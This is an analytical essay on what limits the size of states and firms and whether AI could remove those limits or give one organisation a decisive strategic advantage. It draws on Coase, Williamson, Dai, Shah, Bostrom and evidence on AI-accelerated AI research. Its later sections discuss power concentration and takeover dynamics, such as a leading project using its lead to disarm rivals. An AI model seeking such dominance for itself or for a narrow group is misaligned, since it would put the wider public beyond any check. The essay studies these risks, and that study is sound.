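The number of states has risen over the past eighty years. Alberto Alesina, Enrico Spolaore and Romain Wacziarg counted 74 independent countries in 1946 and 192 in 1995, of which 87 had fewer than five million people. Most of the new states came out of European empires, and 15 came out of the Soviet Union. Conquest has also become rare. In *State Death* (2007), Tanisha Fazal counted 66 states that lost their independence between 1816 and 2000. Fifty lost it by force, nearly all of them before 1946. Some states still merge. East Germany joined West Germany in 1990, a clear case of a compatible rival entering on the stronger side's terms. But Egypt and Syria stayed united for only three years, and Singapore stayed in Malaysia for only two.

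Circumscription alone can't explain this, since defeated peoples now have nowhere on Earth to go and should have been absorbed. Alesina and Spolaore offered an economic explanation in *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997). A large country spreads the fixed cost of government over more taxpayers, but its people want more varied things from the government, so fewer of them get what they want.

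Their model places the world's people evenly along a line of length 1, so that people who live close together also have similar preferences. Suppose there are *N* countries of equal size, each with its government in the middle. If a single government for the whole world would cost each person *k*, then *N* governments cost each person *kN*. A person at distance *x* from the government loses *Dx*, where *D* measures how much people mind being ruled by others unlike themselves. The average distance is 1/(4*N*), so the average cost per person is

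*kN* + *D*/(4*N*)

This is lowest when *N*, the number of countries, is half the square root of *D*/*k*. If *k* is 1 and *D* is 100, the best number of countries is five.

| Countries | Cost of government | Average loss from distance | Average total | Total at a border |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 25 | 26 | 51 |
| 3 | 3 | 8.3 | 11.3 | 19.7 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| 7 | 7 | 3.6 | 10.6 | 14.1 |
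| 10 | 10 | 2.5 | 12.5 | 15 |

People near a border pay the same taxes as everyone else but live furthest from the government. In a world of five countries, their combined burden from taxes and distance is 15, against 5 for someone at the centre, and they would do best with seven countries. Alesina and Spolaore show that when people can vote on borders, the stable number of countries is the one that suits border residents, about 40 per cent more than is best for the population as a whole. The majority could pay border regions to stay, but because of the commitment problem, it might later stop paying. A dictator who needs the consent of only a minority prefers too few countries, because larger ones yield more revenue. The spread of democracy should therefore break up some large countries.

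Suppose each person in the example also gains 16 from being able to trade with the whole world, and proportionally less from a smaller market. If borders are closed, people can trade only with fellow citizens, so each person in a country that makes up a third of the world gains a third of 16. This extra advantage of size lowers the best number of countries from five to three. If trade is free, everyone gains the full 16 whatever the size of their country, and the best number is again five. A small country can then live well by selling abroad, as Singapore does.

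In *Economic Integration and Political Disintegration* (2000), Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg found that a large home market helps a country's economy grow, but helps less the more open the country is to trade. This fits the theory, as does the fact that trade barriers fell over the same decades in which the number of countries rose. But most colonies became independent because their people wanted to govern themselves and the European powers had become too weak, or too unwilling, to stop them, not because of a calculation about markets.

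The German states are an awkward case for the theory. Most of them had belonged to a customs union since 1834, which gave them access to a large market while they stayed independent, yet they gave up their independence in the middle of a war. Large countries can also provide defence more cheaply per person, and open trade does not replace it. Small states have been safest since 1945, a period in which few governments have tried to conquer their neighbours outright.

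## What limits an organisation's size, and would AI remove the limit?

Rising powers have often stopped growing because they could not govern what they had conquered, and large firms can become too hard to manage. But size also has advantages, and it is not obvious why these difficulties should ever outweigh them. In *The Nature of the Firm* (1937), Coase asked why one big firm did not carry on all production.

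Coase asked why firms exist at all, given that prices can coordinate an economy without anybody in charge. His answer was that using a market has costs, because a buyer has to find out prices, negotiate, and draw up a contract for each deal. An employer replaces many of these contracts with a single one, in which the worker agrees to follow instructions within certain limits.

Organising work inside a firm also has a cost, which rises as the firm grows. The owner has more to supervise and makes more mistakes about where people and equipment would be most useful. The firm may also have to pay its staff more, because some would rather run a small business of their own. The firm stops growing when one more transaction would cost as much to organise internally as to carry out on the market or inside another firm.

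Suppose a carmaker buys seats from a supplier that can organise its work for 100, and negotiating and enforcing the contract costs 8. The carmaker gains by absorbing the supplier only if it can organise the seat-making for less than 108. If that would cost it 110 because its managers already have a lot to look after, the two firms do better to stay separate.

Inventions can move this boundary in either direction. Coase expected the telephone to enlarge firms, because it made distant branches easier to manage. But he added in a footnote that firms would shrink if the telephone reduced the cost of dealing with outsiders more than the cost of organising work internally. AI could likewise make firms larger or smaller.

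### What gets lost between layers

A large firm needs layers of managers, and messages change as people pass them on. In experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing. The last one was recognisably a cat. In 1967 the economist Oliver Williamson built a theory of firm size on this effect. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) extends his theory. If a fraction *a* of the leader's intent survives each hand-over, *a*ᵐ is left after *m* hand-overs. After five hand-overs, 59 per cent of the intent is left if *a* is 90 per cent, and 95 per cent is left if *a* is 99 per cent.

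A simplified version of Williamson's model shows what this does to the best size for a firm. Suppose every manager has ten subordinates. Each worker at the bottom costs 1.2, including a share of the managers' pay, and would produce goods worth 2 if the leader's intent arrived intact. With *m* hand-overs the firm has 10ᵐ workers, and its profit is

10ᵐ(2*a*ᵐ − 1.2)

| Passed on at each hand-over | Left after five hand-overs | Most profitable number of hand-overs | Workers |
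|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 4 | 10,000 |
| 95% | 77% | 9 | 1 billion |
| 99% | 95% | 50 | No practical limit |

The example exaggerates, because no firm could sell the output of a billion workers without driving down the price. Still, if garbled instructions limit the size of firms, a modest improvement in how accurately they are passed on could allow firms far larger than any that exist.

Economists disagree about whether control loss limits the size of firms. Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller argued that managers who monitor well can stop errors from compounding. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this because, they argue, a copy can never be more faithful than its original. Their claim seems too strong, because a manager who suspects a mistake can check with the sender. Computers routinely check messages for errors, and an AI at the head of a firm could send exactly the same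 instruction to a million other AIs without passing it through layers of managers.

But Williamson also thought leaders lose control because the more they oversee, the less they can take in about each part, and the less detailed their instructions to it can be. He therefore expected some control loss even if subordinates shared their superiors' aims exactly. The economist Kenneth Boulding thought the heads of large, authoritarian organisations were especially likely to end up "operating in purely imaginary worlds".

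Some of what a leader needs to know may never reach the top. Hayek (1945), in *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, made this the centre of his case against central planning. A shipper may know which lorries are travelling half-empty today, and a dealer may know where there is spare stock. Such knowledge goes out of date quickly, and people often cannot put what they know into words. Hayek concluded that the people on the spot should make decisions, using prices to learn what they need to know about the rest of the economy. He was writing about whole economies, but a firm that took over enough of one would face the same difficulty.

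### Why a large firm cannot just leave its parts alone

Williamson (1988), in *The Logic of Economic Organization*, explained why an overloaded leader can't keep expanding a firm through a policy he called selective intervention. Under this policy, the carmaker would buy the seat supplier, let it carry on exactly as before, and step in only when that would help. If this worked, the combined firm would never do worse than the two separate ones and would sometimes do better. By the same reasoning, it could go on to buy every other firm.

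If the supplier's managers still keep their division's profits after the sale, they can increase them by running down machines that now belong to the parent company. The parent controls the accounts, so it can take the division's profits by changing the prices that one part of the firm charges another, or by assigning the division more of the firm's overheads. It can also interfere whenever this suits it and claim to have a good reason. The parent may promise not to, but courts do far less to enforce agreements within a firm than contracts between firms.

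This is a commitment problem, like that of a weak state that disarms in return for a promise. Firms respond by tying pay less to profit and supervising people more closely, which produces the bureaucracy large companies are known for. When General Motors bought EDS, a computer-services company, it made an unusual effort to keep strong incentives. The two then argued for a long time over internal prices, and the arrangement had to change.

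Better forms of organisation have raised the limit before. In the 1920s some large American companies began to reorganise into divisions, each responsible for its own line of business, which freed senior executives from daily operations. Williamson thinks this structure later made it practical for companies to take over unrelated businesses, and that it helps explain the takeovers of the 1960s.

### A firm whose staff all want the same thing

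Many of these costs arise because people in an organisation want different things. Dai (2019) argues in *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do whatever human workers can, would remove most of these costs. Suppose a company replaces all its staff with AIs that are intent-aligned to the chief executive, meaning that they try to do what the chief executive wants. None of them would pad a budget or hide a mistake to protect a career, so the chief executive could stop auditing staff and designing bonuses for them. Dai argues that companies now stop growing when rising coordination costs cancel the advantages of size, so a company without most of those costs would keep growing.

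Some of the advantages come from merging monopolies in different industries. Suppose one firm makes all the engines and another makes all the cars, each car needs one engine, production costs nothing, and the price of a car is 1 minus the number sold. The engine-maker earns the most by charging 0.5. The carmaker then adds its own margin and charges 0.75, so it sells 0.25 cars and the two firms earn 0.1875 between them. A single owner would add no margin to the engines, charge 0.5 for a car, and earn 0.25. Buyers would also be better off. Human companies can merge in this way too, but the merged company is harder to run, and Dai expects AI to remove that obstacle.

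In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale*, Dai extends this reasoning and argues that if only efficiency mattered, copies of one AGI might as well run the whole economy. Some governments might foresee this, nationalise all their productive resources and put them under one AGI, perhaps intent-aligned to a supreme leader or a small group. They could then outcompete countries unwilling to do the same.

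Intent alignment would also remove most of Williamson's objections to selective intervention. An AI managing the seat division would not run down the machines for its own gain or object to the parent taking its profits. The firm could then let each division work like a separate company and step in only where coordination helped, as the economist Robin Hanson has suggested and Dai proposes. This depends on the AIs being aligned, and it does not settle conflicts between the humans at the top. Two chief executives with perfectly obedient workforces would still have to agree which of them would run the merged company, unless their AIs could work out a compromise between the executives' aims.

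A firm like this would also have different reasons for absorbing rivals. Companies now often buy a start-up for its team, but a leader that can copy its own AI workers may have little use for a rival's staff. It would still want the rival's customers, data, factories or computing power. These would be easier to integrate if the leader could put its own AIs in charge of them at once, because it would matter less whether the two firms' people and habits were compatible. The rival would also find it harder to recruit from the leader because, as Bostrom points out in *Superintelligence*, an AI with perfectly loyal parts has no disgruntled employees for competitors to poach or bribe.

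### Copying the workforce

A company cannot copy its best engineer, but it could make as many copies of an AI as it had the computing power to run. A human chief executive has to rely on summaries and can attend only a few meetings. Copies of an AI chief executive could attend every meeting, read every report in full, and share their findings. This might do a lot to relieve the overload at the top that Williamson described, but someone or something would still have to combine those findings.

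In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), the researcher Carl Shulman describes groups of workers who are software copies of human minds and would sacrifice themselves for a common purpose. In a passage that Dai quotes, Shulman suggests that a country which allowed such groups could quickly become dominant if economies doubled every few weeks. Other countries might then drop their own restrictions to keep pace, or the leader might use its advantage to disarm them.

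When growth is very fast, even a small advantage in growth rate soon becomes a large lead. Suppose two economies start out the same size, and one doubles every four weeks while the other doubles every five. After a year the first is six times as large as the second. If they doubled every 20 and 25 years instead, the first would need about 260 years to get that far ahead, which would give the second plenty of time to copy its methods.

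Dai thinks firms of copied humans would stay smaller than firms of AGIs. No single person is best at everything, so an employer has to choose between copying one person for every job and copying several people whose values differ. Copies of an AGI could specialise in different fields and would probably still be loyal to the firm.

Copies still need chips and electricity. If a firm with a fixed amount of computing power doubles the number of copies, each gets half as much. Working in parallel may finish a job sooner, but it doesn't reduce the total computing the job requires, and the copies use some of the firm's computing power to communicate with one another. For many tasks, firms would therefore have a reason to use a few copies with plenty of computing power each, at least while chips are scarce.

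### Moving local knowledge to the centre

AIs that all had the same goals would still need to know what was happening. *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) argues that AI will weaken Hayek's objection by turning local knowledge into data that headquarters can own and use.

One of their examples is a chain of cafés. A manager who owns her café has good reason to study the neighbourhood's tastes, because she could still profit from what she learned if she fell out with the chain. As long as nobody else can acquire her knowledge, the café is worth little without her, and the chain as a whole does better if she owns it. But AI can learn from sales records or recordings of experienced staff at work. Once headquarters can own both the knowledge and the cafés, it may gain more from running them together than it loses by weakening her motivation.

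Even a headquarters that has all the data may be unable to process it. Suppose there are *N* cafés and headquarters can deal with only *K* of them at a time. Let *λ* be the factor by which joint direction multiplies the value of a manager's extra effort, and *α* the share of that value, before the multiplication, that she could obtain on her own. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, central ownership is certain to be better if

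*λ* > (*N*/*K*)(1 + *α*(*N* + 1)/(*N* − 1))

With ten cafés and *α* at 0.2, joint direction has to multiply the value of effort more than sixfold if headquarters can handle only two cafés, but only by 1.25 if it can handle all ten. AI raises *K*, the number of cafés headquarters can handle, because it can read far more than any manager and reason quickly about what it reads.

The weakness is that the condition depends on *N* divided by *K*, and AI may also increase the number of things headquarters has to deal with. If every café used AI to change its menu and prices by the hour, headquarters would have much more to follow. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig acknowledge that machines may multiply the number of unforeseen situations, so that headquarters has to keep improving just to keep up. They also expect local decisions to remain better where a reply from headquarters would come too late, as in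 high-speed trading or drone combat, and where events are so rare that there is little data to learn from. They think such exceptions will cover a shrinking part of the economy, though perhaps not steadily, because small organisations can have an advantage in turbulent times.

### What shared aims leave unsolved

In the discussion below Dai's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah found the argument "quite compelling" for human-level AGI that people could align, but doubted that conflicting aims were the main drawback of size. In the large companies where he had worked, he had not felt at odds with the company, but its plan, in so far as it had one, was too big and complicated for him to understand easily. Explaining the whole plan to every worker might take too much effort even if they were all perfectly loyal.

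Time spent on coordination could limit an organisation's size. Suppose each of *n* copies spends 1 per cent of its time keeping each of the others informed. Together they do *n*(1 − (*n* − 1)/100) copies' worth of useful work, which is 9.1 for ten copies, 25.5 for fifty, and only 1 for a hundred. A central coordinator can reduce this burden. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig count only *n* links in such a system, against *n*(*n* − 1) if every unit deals directly with every other, so a hundred copies would need 100 links instead of 9,900. But the coordinator then has to deal with everything that passes through it.

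Dai replied that a firm could avoid much of this by using Hanson's independent divisions, which do not all need to understand the whole plan. Shah later agreed that conflicting aims were probably the larger problem. Dai remained somewhat unsure, because Hanson had said that people with perfectly matching values could still coordinate badly. Dai found no explanation of what else would go wrong, and got no answer when he asked.

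Shah also pointed out that divisions of one company no longer compete with outsiders. When separate firms try different methods, their success or failure shows which methods work. Dai answered that the company could keep separate accounts and close any division that lost money. This works less well if each division is the only one of its kind, because the owner has nothing to compare it with or replace it with. Shah thought the loss from having less competition was probably small. It could be larger in a new industry, where nobody yet knows what customers want.

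Copies of an AI are also likely to make the same mistakes. If three inspectors each miss one fault in ten independently, only one fault in a thousand gets past all three, but three copies with the same blind spot would all miss one in ten. An attack that fools one copy may fool every copy. A large firm could protect itself by using several different kinds of AI, but it might then have to manage differences in their goals.

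Dai's argument also assumes that one AI, or copies of it, will do all the work. Shah noted that the argument does not apply to a collection of AI services, each built for a particular task, because they could have conflicting aims, as departments do. Dai agreed, but thought that competition would favour a single AGI because it would avoid these conflicts.

### Would competition make states centralise?

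Even if one AGI could run an economy best, governments might not let it. Shah pointed out that a less efficient country doesn't disappear as a less efficient firm does, unless another country conquers it. Without that selection, governments would centralise only if they thought about Dai's argument and were sure enough of it to act. Voters might also prefer a slightly poorer country in which power was more widely spread.

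Dai answered that governments compete for military power, diplomatic power and prestige, and that leaders in authoritarian countries want to centralise anyway. Countries that resisted might survive but would steadily lose influence. Shah accepted that direct military competition would create pressure to centralise. The strength of Dai's case therefore depends partly on how safe from attack a slower-growing country would be.

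Dai himself raised the awkward precedent of the Soviet Union. Many people in the West supported central planning when it looked as if the Soviet economy might overtake theirs, and some had already supported it on theoretical grounds. This suggests that countries copy a system they believe is winning. It also shows that a persuasive theory that central control is efficient can be wrong.

Companies might meet legal limits sooner than governments. Shah expected competition law to stop a single firm from taking over the economy. Dai thought the law might not prevent mergers between monopolies in different industries, since they don't compete with each other. Shah guessed that the spirit of the law would still apply, though neither claimed to be an expert.

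### AI also makes markets cheaper

Coase's footnote about the telephone suggests another objection. *The Coasean Singularity?* (Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI agents could find suppliers, negotiate with them, write contracts, and check that both sides keep to them. Coase argued that firms exist largely to avoid the cost of these tasks. If that cost fell close to zero, a carmaker might buy its seats, accounting and even parts of its management from specialists, with agents handling thousands of small contracts.

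An AI agent can ask many suppliers for quotes at once and keep haggling without taking time from other work. A small firm could therefore bargain with some of the skill that only large purchasing departments now have. Agents may also make it practical to match buyers with sellers using complicated methods that have so far required people to rank more options than they have the patience for.

Shahidi and colleagues expect AI to significantly change what firms make themselves and what they buy, but they don't predict that firms will shrink. They also describe several ways markets could remain difficult to use. Job applications that take no effort to write can flood employers, who then find it harder to choose. Sellers may disguise their prices so that AI agents can't easily compare them. Many economists once expected the internet to end price differences between sellers, but it mostly didn't.

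Dai's argument suggests that faster negotiation can narrow the advantage of common ownership but not remove it. Agents for a buyer and a seller can negotiate quickly, but the buyer and seller still want different prices and have reasons to conceal what they would accept. Two divisions run by copies of an AI aligned to the same person would have no such reasons. However, size also brings overload and shared errors, so which arrangement is more efficient depends on how much AI reduces each of these problems.

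The number of firms might also be a poor guide to how power is distributed. There could be more independent firms than today, but many of the small ones could depend on agents rented from a few AI companies. Shahidi and colleagues think agent suppliers will probably be as concentrated as the developers of the underlying models if suppliers need to own a model to succeed. A platform that provides its customers' agents could also steer them towards its own products.

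### What the evidence shows so far

Earlier information technology seems to have helped large firms. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system in the 1980s to tell each shop when to mix dough, what to bake, and when to hand out free samples. Walmart began linking its shops to headquarters by satellite in 1987, and central managers decided what each shop would stock. The four largest American retailers' share of sales rose from less than 15 per cent in the 1970s to more than 40 per cent. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees received more than half of retail spending in 1982 but only about a quarter by 2017.

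The pattern extends beyond shops. Across the American private sector, the share of the four largest firms in an industry has risen by 5 to 8 percentage points since the late 1990s. Studies cited by Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find that firms which invest heavily in information technology grow larger, and that large software investments come before gains in market share. That order makes it less likely that firms simply buy more software because they have grown, but good management could still explain both the investment and the growth.

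These figures don't establish whether AI would remove the limit on size, because they mostly concern older technology that recorded and transmitted information but could not negotiate or manage. Higher national concentration also doesn't always leave customers with less choice. In the computer industry itself, Intel and Microsoft became dominant while doing a much narrower range of work than earlier industrial giants, and IBM adapted by no longer making much of what it had once made for itself. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig leave to future research whether firms that adopt AI become more centralised and whether industries that use more of it become more concentrated.

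Studies show that firms that spend heavily on technology grow mainly in sales, not in staff. With AI, sales could outgrow staff by much more. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has predicted billion-dollar companies with a single employee. Such a company could still hold a large share of its market.

Evidence on teams of AI agents is just as hard to interpret. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite two studies from 2025. In one, by Mert Cemri and colleagues, teams of agents built on language models often failed to beat a single well-designed agent and sometimes gave less accurate answers. In the other, a single search agent outperformed several searching together. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig take this as a sign that one powerful AI may be better than many, which would favour centralisation. But agents in such a team usually work on the same task for the same user, so conflicting aims probably don't explain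 most of their failures. The results therefore also support Shah's point that loyal workers can coordinate badly. A firm that outgrew what one agent could handle would need a team and face the same problem. The problem may have eased, since AI agents have become much more capable since these studies.

### What would settle the question

To apply Coase's condition, researchers would need to measure how much more it costs a firm to make a part than it costs a specialist, and compare that with the cost of using the market. Suppose a carmaker needs seats and engines. Making seats would cost it 10 more than it costs a specialist, and making engines would cost it 6 more. Using the market costs 8 for either, so the carmaker buys the seats and makes the engines.

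| | Extra cost of making seats | Extra cost of making engines | Cost of using the market | What the carmaker makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10 | 6 | 8 | Engines |
| AI halves all three costs | 5 | 3 | 4 | Engines |
| AI helps managers more | 3 | 1.8 | 6 | Seats and engines |
| AI helps markets more | 7.5 | 4.5 | 2 | Neither |

Firms grow if AI reduces the extra cost of organising work in-house by a larger proportion than it reduces the cost of using the market, and shrink if the reverse is true. To tell which will happen, researchers would have to compare the full cost of the same job done in-house and bought from outside, before and after firms adopt AI, including the time spent supervising, negotiating and checking. Evidence that AI makes either management or contracts cheaper is not enough on its own.

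A rougher measure is the share of the value of a firm's sales that it produces itself instead of buying from suppliers. If that share rises among firms that adopt AI, compared with similar firms that do not, AI is probably making it easier to manage work inside a firm by more than it is making it easier to buy that work from suppliers. Headcount would be misleading, because a firm can replace staff with AI while taking on more work.

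Neither measure shows how large a firm could become by buying competitors that do the same work. That depends on how quickly coordination costs rise with size. Researchers could test this by giving teams of 1, 100 and 10,000 copies of the same AI equal computing power per copy, setting them work that can be divided up, and comparing output per copy. If output per copy held steady, Dai's argument would look much stronger. If it fell sharply even though every copy had the same aims, firms run by AI would still have a size limit, though it might be far larger than any firm today.

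## Could AI give one organisation a decisive lead?

A firm run by AI could overtake all its rivals even if some things still limited its size. It would only have to grow faster than they did for long enough.

A head start leads to dominance only if being ahead also makes an organisation grow faster. Suppose two organisations hold 60 and 40 units of compute, the chips and computing time that AI models need. If both double every year, the leader has 480 units after three years and the follower 320. The gap has widened from 20 units to 160, but the leader's share is still 60 per cent. If the leader doubles every six months instead, it reaches 3,840 units while the follower still has 320, and its share rises to 92 per cent.

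People in the industry usually describe leads in months. If capability doubles every *T* months and the follower is *m* months behind, the leader's capability is 2^(*m*/*T*) times the follower's.

| Doubling time | Leader's advantage with a two-month lag | With a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.1 times | 1.4 times |
| 6 months | 1.3 times | 2 times |
| 3.6 months | 1.5 times | 3.2 times |
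| 1 month | 4 times | 64 times |

A follower that stays exactly six months behind still loses ground in this sense if progress speeds up.

### Training once and running many copies

A developer pays to train a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that this produces increasing returns, in which doubling the inputs more than doubles the output. With twice the compute, a developer can run twice as many copies. It can also use twice as much compute for training, which produces a better model that gets more done with the same chips.

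In Epoch AI's model, output is proportional to

*I* × *T*ᶜ

*I* is the compute that runs the copies, *T* is now the compute used for training, and *c* measures how well one can replace the other. If *c* is 1, a model with ten times the training compute needs only a tenth of the running compute to produce the same output, and doubling both kinds of compute quadruples output. If *c* is only one-half, doubling both still multiplies output by about 2.8. Epoch AI's earlier work suggests that *c* is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty.

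If the organisations with 60 and 40 units of compute divide it between training and running in the same way, and *c* is 1, the leader produces 1.5², or 2.25, times as much as the follower. Its 60 per cent share of the compute therefore gives it 69 per cent of their combined output.

Epoch AI acknowledges that the model has limits. Extra training can replace the compute used to run an AI model only over a range of perhaps a few thousandfold, and beyond some point it no longer makes the AI model noticeably better at a given task. The calculation also ignores prices, though a firm that quadruples its output may have to sell it for less. And the leader's advantage stays at 2.25 unless the leader uses the extra output to grow.

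### AI that speeds up AI research

The extra output can be used for research. An organisation with the best model can use it to develop the next one while its rivals still have only weaker models.

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks examining this process at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. It found that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Faster growth in training compute did not explain the change. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports METR's best guess that about 80 per cent of the speed-up came from Anthropic's use of its own AI, but Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind that figure from the public version.

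Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of AI progress, it must have sped up researchers by far more. Capability grows through more training compute and better algorithms. Suppose each used to contribute half of the progress. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, progress in algorithms has to triple for the total to double, because (1 + 3)/2 = 2. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' work and compute for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, progress in algorithms rises with the square root of each, so tripling it without extra experiments takes nine times the work. New ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra guesses that the speed-up is now about tenfold. Anthropic's staff put it at about twelvefold in informal polls.

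The same square root also slows progress. If compute for experiments is fixed, ten times the research work yields 3.2 times the progress in algorithms, and a hundred times the work yields only ten times. O'Shei (2026), in *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits*, makes this objection to forecasts of runaway progress. AI can write and debug an experiment in hours, but the experiment still has to wait for chips and power. METR saw no sign of bottlenecks serious enough to stop further acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic also redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

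The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its AI agents, working alone, completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. They succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models. OpenAI's researchers told the company that people had supplied most of the key ideas behind its latest models, according to the Russian site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). On OpenAI's version of an index that combines many tests, its models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's estimate for the period since late 2024 is 14 points a year, so the acceleration is much smaller than Anthropic's.

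Another measure, pretraining loss, changed far more. Developers train a model to predict text before they refine it, and this loss measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. OpenAI published the figure for 13 of its models. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculated that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

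The feedback loop could explain this, but The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that OpenAI mainly credits long-term research and spending on compute, and only partly automation. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. A company that catches up on delayed work improves quickly for a while, but that is no reason to expect its lead to keep growing.

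### Profits that buy more compute

A leader can also sell access to its models and spend the profits on chips. If every organisation earned the same return on its compute, reinvesting profits would leave their shares of total compute unchanged. But suppose the leader's better models earn it enough to expand its compute by 50 per cent a year, while the follower expands by 25 per cent. If they start with 60 and 40 units of compute, the leader's share reaches 79 per cent after five years.

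Customers seem willing to pay extra for the best models. OpenRouter is a marketplace that gives software developers access to hundreds of models, including open-weight ones, whose makers publish the trained parameters for others to run. By August 2026, eight of its ten most heavily used models were open-weight, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But the Linux Foundation found that closed models took 96 per cent of revenue there between May and September 2025. The revenue figure is older, so closed models' share may have fallen since.

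A leader's profits give it less of an advantage when investors will fund a follower that is losing money. OpenAI and Anthropic grew on investors' money. The leader's advantage would be greater if investors became unwilling to back anyone else.

### When would a lead be decisive?

Bostrom calls a lead a decisive strategic advantage if it would let its holder dominate all rivals, even if they combined. In *Superintelligence* (2014), he argued that the chance of such a lead depends mainly on the gap between the leading project and the next, and on the length of the "takeoff", the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Gaps of months or a few years have been common in technological races. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If the takeoff lasts days or weeks, a project a few months ahead will probably finish before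 any other begins, but if it lasts decades, several projects will go through it together. Bostrom thought that a takeoff lasting months or a few years could produce either outcome.

As a rough guide, Lanchester's square law implies that an organisation facing three equal rivals would need about 1.7 times the force of each to defeat them one at a time, and more than three times to defeat them together. If capability counted as force, a six-month lead would be too small for either when capability doubles every 12 months, but enough for both when it doubles every 3.6 months. However, nobody knows how to convert test scores into military strength, and the law is of little use when rivals have nuclear weapons.

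Hanson doubts that any project would get so far ahead. In a 2008 debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, he argued that progress comes mostly from many small improvements made by different organisations, which sell them to each other or copy them. A project would have to improve faster than all the others combined unless it traded with them, which would help them grow too. His argument is weakest if a single discovery matters more than all the small improvements, or if one organisation can run more AI researchers than everyone else combined.

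Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made a related argument in *Takeoff speeds* (2018). Before anyone builds an AI that transforms the world, somebody will build a slightly worse one that is still extremely valuable. Many organisations will compete to build that one, so the eventual leader will start in a world that is already changing fast and has many capable rivals. An obscure organisation is therefore unlikely to become dominant suddenly. Leads could still be large, because smooth progress can be very fast, and a lag of a few months matters more when it is.

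In *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers a country that pulls ahead without attacking anybody. Ordinarily, large countries don't tend to grow faster than small ones over the long run, and poorer countries can catch up by copying richer ones. Once AI and robots can do nearly all work, including making more chips and robots, a bigger economy can also grow faster. Epoch AI's model gives the same result when the AIs are used to make more chips.

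In a simplified example, an economy's growth rate doubles whenever its size does. The leader's first doubling takes a year, the second six months, the third three months, and so on.

| Month | Leader | Follower | Leader's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 12 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 18 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 21 | 480 | 96 | 83% |
| 22.5 | 960 | 107 | 90% |

Both economies follow the same rule, and the follower never falls more than a year behind. It reaches the leader's starting size of 60 units at month 12 and would reach 960 at month 34.5. The leader's share still rises from 60 to 90 per cent because the economies now grow much more in a year.

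Growth like this can't continue indefinitely. Cunningham expects AI that could do everything people do to transform the economy, but still writes in *Taking AGI Literally* that land, energy and minerals must eventually limit growth. If the leader in the example stopped at 960, the follower would catch up a year later. The lead would then be decisive only if the leader used that year, for example to claim the scarce resources or disarm its rival. The example also leaves out copying, which would let the follower catch up sooner.

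### How far apart are the developers?

METR measures an AI model's capability by its time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that the time horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people take. The doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, though the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

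Open-weight models give a rough idea of how quickly others catch up with the leaders. For each one, the researcher Sebastian Raschka counts the days between the release of the first publicly sold closed model that scored at least as well and the publication of the open model's weights. The lag is mostly between two and six months, according to the Japanese summary of his work in HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* It was 130 days for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3 and 175 for Amazon's Ergo. The Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model in early December 2026, matched a version of Claude that had come out 64 days earlier.

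A model's lag is shortest on the day it is released. Kimi K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model on 3 December, so the lag had grown from 64 days to 93. At METR's doubling time, a 64-day lag corresponds to a 1.5-fold difference in time horizon, and a 93-day lag to a 1.8-fold difference.

Other estimates are similar. Epoch AI's *open weights vs closed weights models* puts the average gap at three months. Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, puts it at 4.4 months and finds that open models are improving faster, with a doubling time of 3.9 months against 5.5 for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. Mozilla campaigns for open models, but yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* also shows the gap narrowing, from nearly ten months in late 2024 to between two and three and a half by mid-2026.

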